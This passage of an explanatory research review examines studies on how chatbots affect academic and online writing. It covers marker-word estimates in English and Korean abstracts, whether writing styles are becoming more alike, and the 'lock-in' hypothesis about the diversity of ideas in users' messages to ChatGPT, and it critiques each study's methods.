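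Researchers can also rebuild the list for each model. Geng, Dong and Poibeau estimate the contributions of several models at once. For each word $w$, they divide its observed frequency by the frequency projected from before ChatGPT. Leaving out the different prompts they also allow for, they model this ratio as

$$r_w \approx \eta_0 + \sum_m \eta_m k_{w,m},$$

where $\eta_0$ is the share of human text, $\eta_m$ is the share written by model $m$, and $k_{w,m}$ is how many times as often as people that model uses the word. A computer then looks for the shares that best fit all the words together.

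Suppose an old model uses word A three times as often as people do and word B equally often, while a new model does the reverse. If the old model wrote 10% of the text and the new one 30%, word A will appear at 1.2 times its projected frequency (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3) and word B at 1.6 times (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.9). A researcher who knew only the old model and tracked only word A would put the machine share at 10%, when it is 40%. Tracking both words and accounting for both models would give the right answer. In practice, models write so similarly that classifiers struggle to tell which one wrote a text, so the estimated share for any one model is uncertain.

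Grammatical patterns and longer phrases are harder for a writer to remove than a single word. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares five-word sequences in real papers and in versions that a language model had modified. In both, plain phrases such as "it has been shown that" gave way to more formal ones such as "it has been observed that". But the grammatical patterns typical of models also change. According to *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), modified noun phrases, participial clauses and coordinated nouns are characteristic of models from 2025, whereas bare noun phrases were more characteristic of models from 2023. Researchers would still need to update a list of constructions, though writers might be slower to edit those constructions out.

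### Moving the method to Korean

Almost all of this evidence comes from English, where a computer can find most words by splitting text at the spaces. In Korean, that method counts forms of the same verb as different words, because grammatical endings attach directly to the stem. "Explore" may appear as *tamguhanda*, *tamguhamyeo* or *tamguhal*, depending on its role in the sentence. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) therefore uses software to reduce each form to its dictionary entry before counting. Many Korean verbs also consist of a noun and the suffix *-hada*, which the software would normally split. Lee rejoined the parts, so that *sisahada* ("suggest" or "imply") counted as one verb.

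Lee also adjusted for changes in the journals. In a trial run on a year before ChatGPT, the phrase "conclusion and suggestions" appeared 33 times as often as expected because some journals had started to put section labels in their abstracts. Lee removed the labels and kept only journals with at least five abstracts both before and after ChatGPT's release. As a placebo test, Lee projected word frequencies for 2022 from the four previous years. Apart from leftover section labels, no style word exceeded its projection by more than 0.7 percentage points.

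The final collection contains 398,296 abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. Word use in the Korean abstracts was almost normal in 2023 and began to change in late 2024, about a year later than in the English abstracts of the same articles. By 2026, *sisahada* appeared in 21.4% of Korean abstracts, compared with a projected 5.3%. The plainer *araboda* ("look into") had fallen to 1.3%, compared with a projected 5.7%.

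Korean marker words have also declined. The share of abstracts containing "contribute" rose to 11.9% in 2025 and fell to 7.8% in 2026, and "emphasise" and "explore" also became less common. When Lee had models draft abstracts from real titles, GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, used "contribute" in 77% of them. Two OpenAI models from 2026 used it in no more than 6% and used verbs such as *sisahada* instead. English-language jokes about "delve" are unlikely to explain this turnover, so it is some of the best evidence that new models change which words are markers.

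Lee estimated how many abstracts chatbots had processed by choosing marker words using half of the journals and measuring their excess in the other half, so that a chance rise in the first half couldn't inflate the result. The lower bound on the share rose from 7.8% in 2024 to 33.0% in 2026. But some of the words may reflect new research topics. Counting only the words that three language models independently classed as style lowers the 2026 bound to 14.7%. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator, which is meant to recover the full share, gives 72.1%. Like the English estimates, all three figures depend on the assumption that people haven't adopted the new vocabulary themselves.

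If chatbots caused the change, they probably did more than correct grammar. When Lee asked two OpenAI models to polish 100 abstracts from 2019, the share containing *sisahada* rose from 9% to only 10% or 11%. When one of the models wrote abstracts of normal length from titles alone, the share was 27%, close to the level in real abstracts from 2026. Authors were not simply translating chatbot-written English either, because the Korean markers also spread in articles whose English abstracts contained no chatbot vocabulary, at an estimated 30% to 66% of the rate in articles whose English abstracts did.

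## Whether writing styles are becoming more alike

Writers' average use of "delve" can rise or fall while the differences between them shrink, grow or stay the same, so a change in the average doesn't show whether they are becoming more alike.

Suppose five people write sentences that average 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 words. A year later, their averages are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22. The group's mean is 20 both times, so a study that compared only means would find no change. But the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, has fallen from 32 to 2. If each person's average had instead risen by five words, the mean would have risen to 25 and the variance would still be 32.

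Researchers also have to choose whether to measure variety within a text or between texts. A writer who rarely repeats a word has a varied vocabulary, but if everyone starts writing that way, their texts may become more similar. The two main studies reached opposite conclusions largely because they measured different kinds of variety.

### Stories, local news and abstracts

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured how much texts differ from one another. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. The team collected creative stories from a Reddit forum, articles from the local news site Patch, and arXiv abstracts on language processing and computer vision. All three collections start in January 2018. The Reddit stories and arXiv abstracts run to November 2024, but the Patch articles end in November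 2023, only a year after ChatGPT's release.

They scored every text on five features of complexity. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number. The second feature is the number of words that occur only once. Shannon entropy is high when a text uses many different words at similar rates, and Simpson's index is the chance that two words picked at random from the text are the same. The fifth feature is the average distance between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject. For each month, they calculated the variance of each feature across texts, then averaged the five variances. A low average means that the month's texts were about equally complex, whether simple or elaborate.

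To see whether this variance changed when ChatGPT appeared, they fitted a line with a possible break:

$$v_t = b_0 + b_1\,t + b_2\,\text{ONSET}_t + b_3\,\text{POST}_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $v_t$ is the variance at time $t$. ONSET is 0 before the launch and 1 afterwards, so $b_2$ measures a sudden jump. POST is the time since the launch, so $b_3$ measures a change in slope. The table gives the estimates with their p-values in brackets.

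| Collection | Texts | Trend before launch | Jump at launch | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 80,238 | −0.0008 (<0.001) | −0.04 (0.70) | −0.0014 (<0.001) |
| Reddit | 318,490 | −0.0002 (0.11) | +0.42 (0.10) | −0.0021 (<0.001) |
| Patch | 379,583 | +0.0003 (0.001) | −1.41 (<0.001) | −0.0022 (0.049) |

Variance on arXiv and Reddit fell faster in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, though it didn't drop immediately. On arXiv it had already been falling, and the slope went from −0.0008 to −0.0022, so a little over a third of the later decline would have happened if the earlier trend had continued.

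The size of the change is harder to judge. The paper says it counts time in months, but the relative sizes of its standard errors fit a count in days. If the count is in days, and if the team standardised the variance as they did for their graphs, the extra decline by November 2024 was about 1.0 standard deviation of the monthly series on arXiv (730 days × 0.0014) and 1.5 on Reddit. That is large compared with the usual movement from month to month, but it doesn't show what share of the variety disappeared.

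Only Patch shows an immediate drop, which is odd because people took up chatbots gradually. A change in who contributed to Patch, or in the kinds of notices it carried, could also cause a sudden drop. Sourati and colleagues still describe an immediate shock in their discussion as if it were a general finding. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a summary for journalists, repeats this and adds that chatbot use reduced the complexity of language. In fact, the variance of complexity fell, while the averages of the five features rose.

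### Does AI use predict the change?

The break model uses only the calendar. To bring in chatbot use itself, the team estimated the share of AI-written texts in each month with Binoculars, an AI-text detector that flags text a language model finds unusually predictable. They then ran Granger tests, which compare two forecasts of the variance. One uses only the variance in earlier months, and the other adds the AI share in those months:

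$$v_t = a + \sum_{k=1}^{L} b_k\,v_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{L} c_k\,u_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t.$$

In this equation, $u$ is the AI share and $L$ is the number of past months in the model. If the $c$ terms improve the forecast by more than chance would, past AI use helps predict variance. Despite its name, the Granger causality test cannot show causation, because a third factor could drive both AI use and variance.

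The AI share helped significantly for arXiv, with five past months ($p = 0.036$), and for Reddit, with twenty ($p = 0.002$), but not significantly for Patch, also with twenty ($p = 0.114$). A more flexible version of the test gave the same pattern.

Twenty months of history is a lot for such short series. The Reddit model estimates 41 coefficients from about 62 usable months, which leaves 21 degrees of freedom, so it can fit random variation in the data. The team chose how many months of history to include with the Akaike criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients but tends to allow too many when data are scarce.

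The Patch test had only 8 degrees of freedom, so it could have detected only a very strong relationship. Its test statistic, 2.30, was not much lower than the 2.55 that counted as significant for arXiv. Sourati and colleagues suggest that newsroom standards may have protected Patch from homogenisation, but the test is too weak to show that Patch differs from the other two collections.

They also interpret the twenty months as a delay and suggest that Reddit's users adopted AI more gradually than scientists did. But the twenty months, $L$, is the number of past months the model includes, and the predictive power could come entirely from the previous month. Slow adoption wouldn't cause a delay anyway, because the AI share and the variance come from the same texts, so a machine-written story affects both in the month when someone posts it. The test leaves out that same-month relationship, where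 tool use should show most clearly. It also doesn't show whether more AI use predicts less variety or more, since the result would be just as significant either way.

The measured AI share is unreliable. For arXiv and Reddit, 59 of the 83 months came before ChatGPT was available, when almost every text flagged as AI-written must have been a detector error. For most of the period, the test therefore relates variance in complexity to the rate of false positives. That rate may depend on style, because a detector that looks for predictable text is more likely to flag formulaic human prose. The researchers reply that the detector responds to the level of predictability, whereas they measured the variance of complexity. This answers the objection only if levels and variances change independently, but in their data the averages rose as the variances fell.

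### Other reasons for a narrower spread

Several of the five features depend on the length of the text. The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because the writer repeats words like "the" and "of". Longer texts also tend to have more words that occur only once. If abstracts became more uniform in length, their scores would become more uniform too, even with no change in style. Sourati and colleagues left out Reddit texts of fewer than 200 words but made no other correction for length.

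The earlier decline on arXiv also needs an explanation. Better editing software, stricter conventions or a change in the mix of authors could all have made abstracts more alike, and any of these changes could have sped up after 2022. The paper reports no placebo tests with false launch dates.

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, did run such tests, fitting the same kind of break model to 638,937 preprint abstracts in artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. They often found a change in slope at false dates too, but the change at November 2022 was the largest in 19 of 20 comparisons. This makes it more plausible that something unusual happened to scientific prose around then.

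Most of Hubarava and Ineichen's measures are averages, so they show a shift in style, not a convergence. Their closest measure of variety is how much sentences differ in grammatical depth, which is the number of layers of phrases nested inside one another. This variation turned downward in all four fields. But it is variation between sentences within one abstract, not between abstracts, and they acknowledge that their results do not directly demonstrate homogenisation.

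### What a chatbot does to a thousand texts

An experiment avoids most of these problems. Sourati and colleagues had three language models rewrite 1,000 arXiv abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT. One instruction was simply to rephrase the text, and another was to use the best syntax and grammar and make any other necessary revisions. The team averaged the five features into one score per text and compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting.

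| Version | Variance, arXiv | Variance, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Human original | 0.0090 | 0.0091 |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | 0.0070 | 0.0063 |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | 0.0071 | 0.0068 |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | 0.0071 | 0.0076 |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | 0.0074 | 0.0069 |
| Llama 3, rephrase | 0.0064 | 0.0045 |
| Llama 3, grammar | 0.0111 | 0.0069 |

The variance fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Ten of those falls were statistically significant, ranging from 18% to 51%, but the other, for Gemini's rephrased Reddit stories, could be due to chance. The variance rose by 23% in the remaining comparison, in which Llama corrected the grammar of arXiv abstracts. GPT-3.5 also reduced the variance under ten other instructions, including requests for plain language and for a more academic style.

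This comparison is much better evidence of causation than the time series, because the rewriting is the only difference between the two sets of texts. It shows that a chatbot can make existing prose more uniform without being asked to. It is also an extreme case, in which a thousand people use the same model with the same instruction and accept whatever it returns. The paper's headline range of 21% to 50% comes from these rewrites and is not an estimate of how much variety Reddit or arXiv has lost.

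Rewriting also made it harder for classifiers to guess writers' traits, such as age group, gender and personality. The classifiers were trained on original texts, and their F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.06 lower on average for the rewritten versions. They still did better than chance. The team did not retrain them on rewritten texts, so some clues to these traits may have changed form rather than disappeared.

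### When only some writers use a chatbot

A real archive mixes texts that a chatbot has polished with texts that it hasn't, and this makes its variance harder to interpret. Let $\beta$ be the polished share, $\sigma^2$ the variance among unpolished texts, $k\sigma^2$ the variance among polished ones, and $d$ the difference between the two groups' averages. The variance of the whole archive is

$$V = (1-\beta)\,\sigma^2 + \beta k\,\sigma^2 + \beta(1-\beta)\,d^2.$$

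The last term is there because polishing moves texts away from everyone else's as well as closer to each other. Suppose a chatbot polishes 30% of the texts, lowers the variance among them by a quarter and shifts their average by 0.6 standard deviations. In units of $\sigma^2$, the total variance is 0.70 + 0.225 + 0.076, or almost exactly 1. The archive's overall variance has barely changed, even though the chatbot's users have become more alike. If everyone used the chatbot, the variance would fall to 0.75.

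According to *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, arXiv authors who adopted GPT moved markedly towards its style after ChatGPT's release, while the writing of those who did not adopt it changed less. Chatbots could therefore have affected the variety of writing styles in their first years even if the overall variance had stayed flat.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out where this might lead. In their mathematical model, a style is a list of shares, one for each linguistic feature. Author $i$ has a preferred style $r_i$ but feels some pressure to conform to the chatbot's style $q$. After many rounds of writing, the author settles at

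$$p_i = (1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda q,$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 (no pressure to conform) to 1 (complete conformity). If two authors feel the same pressure, the difference between them is

$$p_i - p_j = (1-\lambda)(r_i - r_j).$$

The chatbot's style, $q$, cancels out of the differences between authors. With $\lambda = 0.2$, every difference shrinks by a fifth and the variance of each feature's share falls by 36%. Retraining the chatbot on the authors' new writing changes the style they converge towards but not the distance between them. If $\lambda$ varies from author to author, however, $q$ no longer cancels, and two people with the same taste can end up writing differently because one conforms more.

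Thejaswi and colleagues also find that chatbots adapted to individual users can preserve differences that a shared chatbot would reduce. They tested the model only on simulated authors, so it gives no estimate of $\lambda$ for real people. But the model suggests that avoiding notorious words would add little variety if everyone chose the same replacements.

### Forty-four years of conference papers

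Kosch and colleagues examined the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and concluded that the papers had not become more alike. Their archive runs from 1982 to 2026, so they could compare the recent change with every earlier one.

Their main measure of vocabulary is MTLD, which is roughly how many words a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. Unlike the type-token ratio, MTLD stays fairly stable as texts get longer. The team also calculated it on only the first 1,500 words of every paper, and on that basis MTLD rose by 18.9% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, more than between any earlier pair of neighbouring three-year periods. Sentence rhythm, measured by how much sentence length varies within a paper, hardly changed.

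Words also grew longer, but the team argue that this change began before chatbots. They fitted two straight lines to the yearly figures and placed the break between them where the fit was best. That was 2021 for the share of long words and 2022 for average word length. Authors submitted the papers for the 2021 conference in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

| Measure (yearly median) | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
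|---|---|---|---|
| Average word length, in letters | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| MTLD, first 1,500 words | 93.6 | 91.8 | 128.9 |

The yearly medians, however, show that average word length rose by about 0.1 letters from 2020 to 2023 and by about 0.4 from 2023 to 2026. MTLD was slightly lower in 2023 than in 2020, so all of its rise came after 2023. The first papers whose authors could have used ChatGPT appeared in 2024. When a curve rises gently and then steepens, a single-break model can place the break well before the steep part. The drift towards longer words probably began before chatbots, but most of it came afterwards, which fits the team's description of language models as an accelerant.

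The team show that a new mix of research topics can't be the whole explanation. A classifier given only function words, such as "of" and "while", scored 0.864 at distinguishing papers from before and after 2024, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score for a placebo split at 2014 was 0.581.

The team can't rule out that the results reflect a change in who writes CHI papers. The caption of the paper's overview figure mentions a same-author control, but according to the limitations section, the team did not run one. CHI published 746 papers in 2021 and 1,703 in 2026, so many of the recent authors may be new to the conference. CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, the year of one of the breaks.

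Shared phrasing is the only one of their measures that compares papers directly with each other. For each year, the team repeatedly drew 25 papers, cut each to 2,000 words and calculated the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of them. This share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. Removing phrases about artificial intelligence barely changed the rise.

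Chatbots can't have started the rise in shared phrasing, because it began in 2021. If they were making authors reuse the same phrases, 2026 should have been the highest year, but it wasn't. That is only one year, though, and the measure is easily distorted. An earlier version showed shared phrasing falling in recent years because the text still included the publisher's copyright notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 papers sampled for 2020.

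### How both can be right

Kosch and colleagues say that their results contradict those of Sourati and colleagues, and that the evidence for homogenisation comes mostly from controlled experiments. They overlook the hundreds of thousands of published texts in Sourati and colleagues' study. They also treat a richer vocabulary within each paper as the opposite of greater similarity between papers.

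One study can correctly report that vocabulary has become more varied while another correctly reports that writing has become more uniform, because the first measures variety within each text and the second measures differences between authors. Suppose one author uses 40 different words in every hundred and another uses 60. If a chatbot edits both authors' texts so that each uses 70, the average variety within a text rises from 50 to 70, and the difference between the authors falls from 20 to zero.

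The data fit this explanation. In all three collections that Sourati and colleagues studied, the averages of the vocabulary features rose after ChatGPT's release, much as MTLD rose at CHI. The two studies therefore broadly agree about variety within texts. They appear to disagree because only one also measured the spread of those scores across texts.

The shared-phrasing result is real evidence against convergence, but it covers only exact wording. "Not just a tool but a partner" and "not just a habit but a norm" follow the same pattern but share no four-word phrase. A richer vocabulary also makes exact matches less likely, so papers could become more alike in sentence structure while sharing fewer phrases.

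The studies also cover different texts and years. One used computer-science abstracts, amateur fiction and local news, none later than November 2024. The other used full papers from a single field, and its largest changes came in 2026. Abstracts are short and follow strict conventions, so their style may converge sooner than that of 10,000-word papers. Newer models may also write differently from those people used in 2023 and 2024.

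Even measures of the same kind of variety can disagree. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* found that, in papers on language processing, passages written after ChatGPT's release and passages edited by a language model tended to score lower on Simpson's measure of diversity but higher on entropy. Simpson's measure depends mostly on the most common words, while entropy gives more weight to rare ones. A text that uses a few common words more often but also adds many rare ones can therefore score as less varied on Simpson's measure and more varied on entropy.

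Researchers can also test whether authors' native languages are becoming harder to identify from their English, as would be expected if writing styles are converging. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained language models to do this using the titles and abstracts of papers. The better of the two models was right for 72.8% of papers published up to 2015 and 63.3% of those from 2023 to 2025. Most of the fall came between the first period and 2016–2022, when machine translation improved greatly but ChatGPT was not yet available. The later fall was not statistically significant, although with only 400 papers per period, the test would usually miss a true drop of five percentage points.

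Utami and Sasano conclude that writing tools were already making academic English more uniform before ChatGPT, which fits the earlier decline in variance on arXiv. When they had recent language models rewrite the abstracts, accuracy fell more than it had between the periods.

The CHI papers could settle much of the dispute. Kosch and colleagues already have a length-matched MTLD score for every paper but report only the median for each year. The variance of those scores in each year since 1982 would show whether authors' vocabularies are becoming more similar in variety, and whether any convergence began before chatbots.

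## Variety of ideas in messages to ChatGPT

People with different writing styles can hold the same opinions, so measures of style don't show whether ideas are becoming more alike. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the variety of ideas in people's messages to ChatGPT.

Qiu and colleagues start from a possible loop between chatbots and their users. A company trains a model partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. The model repeats popular views, users take its answers as independent support for what they already thought, and the company trains the next model on their strengthened opinions. Suppose thousands of users tell a chatbot that a certain diet cures migraines, and the next version recommends it. Each user now seems to have a well-informed second opinion, but the model learned it from the users. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize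 that a population in such a loop will eventually settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift, which they call lock-in.

### The threshold for lock-in

In one mathematical model, a chatbot and $N-1$ people try to estimate an unknown number, such as a diet's average effect. At every step, each of them takes an independent, noisy measurement. The people also look at the chatbot's latest estimate and the chatbot looks at theirs, but the people never consult each other.

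Each estimate has a precision, the reciprocal of its variance, which expresses how certain its holder is. A person multiplies the chatbot's precision by a trust level, $\lambda_2$, and adds the result to their own. The chatbot does the same with each person's precision, using $\lambda_1$. A trust level of 1 means taking the other's certainty at face value, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. If $p_t$ is the precision that comes from one's own measurements, total precision is

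$$q^{\text{person}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2\,q^{\text{bot}}_t, \qquad q^{\text{bot}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + (N-1)\,\lambda_1\,q^{\text{person}}_t.$$

Putting the first equation into the second shows that the chatbot's certainty comes back to it two steps later, multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. The echo fades if this product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so the threshold for lock-in is

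$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1.$$

A chatbot with 100 users ($N = 101$) and trust levels of 0.1 is exactly on the threshold, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Each user takes on a tenth of the chatbot's certainty, and a tenth of that returns to the chatbot from each of the 100 users, so the total returned equals the chatbot's original certainty. The estimates still approach the truth in this case, but everyone becomes overconfident because they count the same measurements again on every round trip. Over ten round trips, the echo grows 6.7-fold if the trust levels are 0.11, which makes the product 1.21, and shrinks to about an eighth if they are 0.09.

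Above the threshold, the certainty that comes from repeating the earliest measurements grows exponentially, while new measurements add certainty only at a steady rate. The group soon stops learning, and Qiu and colleagues prove that its chance of ever reaching the truth is zero. However, a belief counts as "false" here if it is not exactly right, and the error can be small. A rough calculation from the model's equations gives a permanent error of about 3% of the typical error in one measurement when trust levels are 0.11, because the group's final estimate still averages roughly twenty early measurements from each of 100 people. The error would be larger if trust were higher, and much larger if everyone's measurements had the same bias, a case the model excludes.

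The result depends mainly on people counting their own opinions twice. If they took into account that the chatbot had learned from them, they would not mistake those opinions for new evidence.

Lock-in also depends on the chatbot adding up its users' certainty. With 1.2 billion users and trust levels of 0.1, the product would be 12 million, far above the threshold. But if the chatbot averaged its users, giving each a weight of $1/(N-1)$, the number of users would cancel out and lock-in would require $\lambda_2 > 1$, meaning that people would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a huge number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in. They also note that fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without human data work against it.

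In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that a similar loop can even help people learn. In their model, people receive evidence once, at the start, and then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts and an AI system trained on everyone's beliefs. If the system updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting its training data bring the final consensus closer to the average of all the original evidence across a broad range of social networks. If it updates too quickly, no weighting does so reliably. Systems that each learn from a local group or a single topic improve learning in every network they considered.

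Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small GPT model. Each copy held a belief about a contested question from Reddit and consulted an "authority", which was another copy that had read the group's beliefs. On all four questions, the group ended up near one extreme. The prompts made this likely because they described the authority as an expert and required the copies to take an unambiguous stance. The copies also received no new evidence that could have moderated their beliefs.

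### Turning messages into a diversity score

Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, for evidence from real people. *WildChat* (2024) describes offering free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and asking users to agree to the collection and sharing of their data. The version the team analysed has about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over twelve months, with a four-month gap in the GPT-4 data. The team removed 97,809 conversations whose first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others, because most of these probably came from automated software.

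A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, keeping the user's separate from the chatbot's. The user's included both concepts they mentioned and related ones. In the paper's example, a user asks whether any government has studied "reality shifting", and the concepts include "government" (mentioned) and "conspiracy theory" (related). The team arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broader clusters towards the root. They focused on "value-laden" concepts, the 2.5% that another model rated as most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

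Their main measure, lineage diversity, is based on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. Let $|\mathcal{T}|$ be the size of the whole tree and $|\mathcal{T}_{l(u,v)}|$ the size of the smallest branch containing both concepts, $u$ and $v$. Then

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \operatorname{E}\big[\,|\mathcal{T}|/|\mathcal{T}_{l(u,v)}|\,\big]}{\log |\mathcal{T}|},$$

where E is the average over random pairs. In a tree of a million concepts, $D$ is 1 if every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both. If the smallest shared branch always has 1,000 concepts, the ratio is 1,000 and $D$ is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, $D$ is 0.

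This measure is very sensitive to repetition. Suppose a collection is perfectly varied except that one concept accounts for 3.2% of mentions. About one random pair in a thousand will then consist of that concept twice, with a ratio of a million. The average ratio rises from 1 to about 1,001, and $D$ falls from 1 to 0.5. One popular task could therefore lower the score considerably even if everyone else's interests stayed the same. WildChat contains such tasks. For example, *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, identifies a distinct cluster of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Restricting the analysis to value-laden concepts should exclude most of those requests, but it also leaves far fewer concepts, so a single repeated essay question or role-play could have more influence.

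### Breaks at new versions

Qiu and colleagues tested whether diversity fell over time and whether its trend turned downward when WildChat's site switched to a new version of GPT. For the second test they used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, then checks whether the slope changes abruptly at that date. The reasoning is that most other influences, such as a growing number of users, change smoothly and shouldn't produce a sharp bend on that day.

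They also fitted a regression to the most active 1% of users to see whether the same person's diversity was lower after each update. The regression controls for the user's identity, the date, language, conversation length and several other factors. The table gives the results for the main measure, lineage diversity of value-laden concepts.

| Test | Direction | p |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in GPT-4 conversations | Down | <0.05 |
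| Trend in GPT-3.5 conversations | Up | <0.05 |
| Change of slope at GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | Down | <0.05 |
| Change of slope at GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | Down | <0.05 |
| Change of slope at GPT-4-0125-preview | Down | <0.05 |
| Effect of each update on the same user | Down | 0.07 |

The abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops in diversity", but the kink test detects changes in slope. A significant result could mean that diversity began to fall, fell faster or rose more slowly.

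The team repeated the tests with five other combinations of measures and filters. The results held up well for two of the three dates, but for the GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 date, four of the six versions of the test showed no significant change. In the regression on active users, all six estimates were negative and two were significant. In those two, each update was associated with a fall of about a tenth of a standard deviation, if the team standardised the measures, as the reported variances suggest. The estimate for the main measure is about the same size relative to that measure's spread.

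Every user experienced an update on the same day, so the thousands of observations in that regression provide information about only a few dates, and adding users wouldn't fix this. The regression also assumes that, without the updates, diversity would have followed a straight line over time. If the real trend was curved, the estimated effect of updates would include some of that curve, because the number of past updates also rises over time. The kink tests allow for curves, but unlike Yakura and colleagues, the team ran no placebo tests with false dates.

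Qiu and colleagues may also have drawn their hypothesis from the same data they used to test it. They write in a workshop abstract that "observations of diversity loss in real-world ChatGPT usage data" prompted the study. If those observations came from WildChat, the p-values overstate the evidence, because the team had already seen the decline before testing for it.

### Different people, different tasks

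Qiu and colleagues' description of WildChat as free of self-selection bias is hard to accept. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat's users, who reached the chatbot through a free site on Hugging Face, may have been unusually technical, unable to pay for ChatGPT, living in countries that ban it, or looking for a place to write explicit material. If any of these groups arrived or left when the site changed its model, the collective diversity of messages would change without any change in people's ideas.

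Turnover among users can have a large effect. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large as changes in individuals, mainly because newcomers used the chatbot differently from earlier users. In WildChat, text generation grew from 22.8% of conversations in spring 2023 to 55.3% by late summer 2024, while simple factual questions fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. People who ask a chatbot to write stories will raise different moral and political concepts from people who ask it for facts, so the concepts in messages can change even if no one's beliefs do.

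The regression on active users partly corrects for turnover because it compares people with themselves. But WildChat identifies users only by an encoded internet address, which several people may share and which may change when someone switches networks. Even a correctly identified person may use a new model for new tasks. Qiu and colleagues reasonably argue that a brief rush to try a new version can't explain a lasting decline, but a better model may also permanently change what people use it for.

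Automated traffic is another concern. The evidence for both hypotheses became stronger when the team put the suspected automated conversations back into the data. They present this as a check on the filter, but it also shows that software sending similar requests can produce the pattern they attribute to people. Any automated traffic the filter missed would push the results in the same direction.

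A user's message can also contain words and ideas that aren't the user's own. People paste in articles, exam questions and earlier chatbot answers, and in a long conversation they often pick up a point the chatbot has just made. The analysis counts concepts in all of this text as the user's. If a new version gave more uniform answers and people pasted them back for revision, measured diversity would fall even if users' own ideas were as varied as before.

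### Where variety grew or stayed the same

In GPT-3.5 conversations, diversity rose for value-laden concepts but fell when the team counted all concepts. The team suggest that people may have moved specialised work from one model to the other, but say this wouldn't explain the large difference in value-laden concepts. Diversity also tended to rise with use among less active users and fall among the most active. The team suspect that people who found the chatbot's answers repetitive stopped using it, while those who stayed found new uses for it.

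Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, come closest to a replication. They studied the opening messages of 139,535 WildChat conversations by 7,955 users, and separated what each user asked for from how they phrased it. Each person's requests and phrasing became more repetitive with experience, but different people's phrasing did not converge. On a scale where 0 means identical text, the average distance between users stayed around 0.156, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 between one user's successive messages. Users began to vary their phrasing again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which shows that a change of model can make people's messages more varied. These results don't refute Qiu and colleagues, because they concern how people phrase requests and not the concepts in them.

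The topics that individuals discuss with ChatGPT also seem to have become more varied. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the complete chat histories of 300 people, who had requested them from OpenAI under European data-protection law. The average Shannon diversity of each person's topics rose from about 1.0 in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, to 1.7 by mid-2025. If the team used natural logarithms, that is like going from 2.7 equally common topics to 5.5. Part of the rise may reflect heavier use, since people who have more conversations usually cover more topics. The measure also covers only variety within each person's use, not differences between people.

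### What would show a loop

Even if new versions did reduce the variety of users' ideas, the loop would be only one possible cause. A new version might favour certain views more strongly because of its safety training, or steer conversations towards fewer subjects, without having learned anything from its users' recent opinions. Qiu and colleagues' test can't separate these possibilities because it doesn't measure what each version learned from users or whether users came to agree with it. Their summary for general readers on the conference website says the findings suggest that people's interaction with AI "could be subtly making our collective thoughts more uniform". The paper is more cautious, saying of the falls in diversity that "we aren't yet certain why there are such drops".

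The team could test for the loop more directly with its own data, which already lists users' and chatbots' concepts separately. If the loop exists, views that are common in users' messages should become more common in the next version's answers, and then more common still among the people who received those answers. Researchers would also have to record which side each message takes, because someone who attacks a policy and someone who defends it mention the same concept. For evidence of cause, Qiu and colleagues propose randomised experiments, run either by AI companies or with a browser extension that alters the chatbot's answers for only some users.

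## Conversational manners and social behaviour

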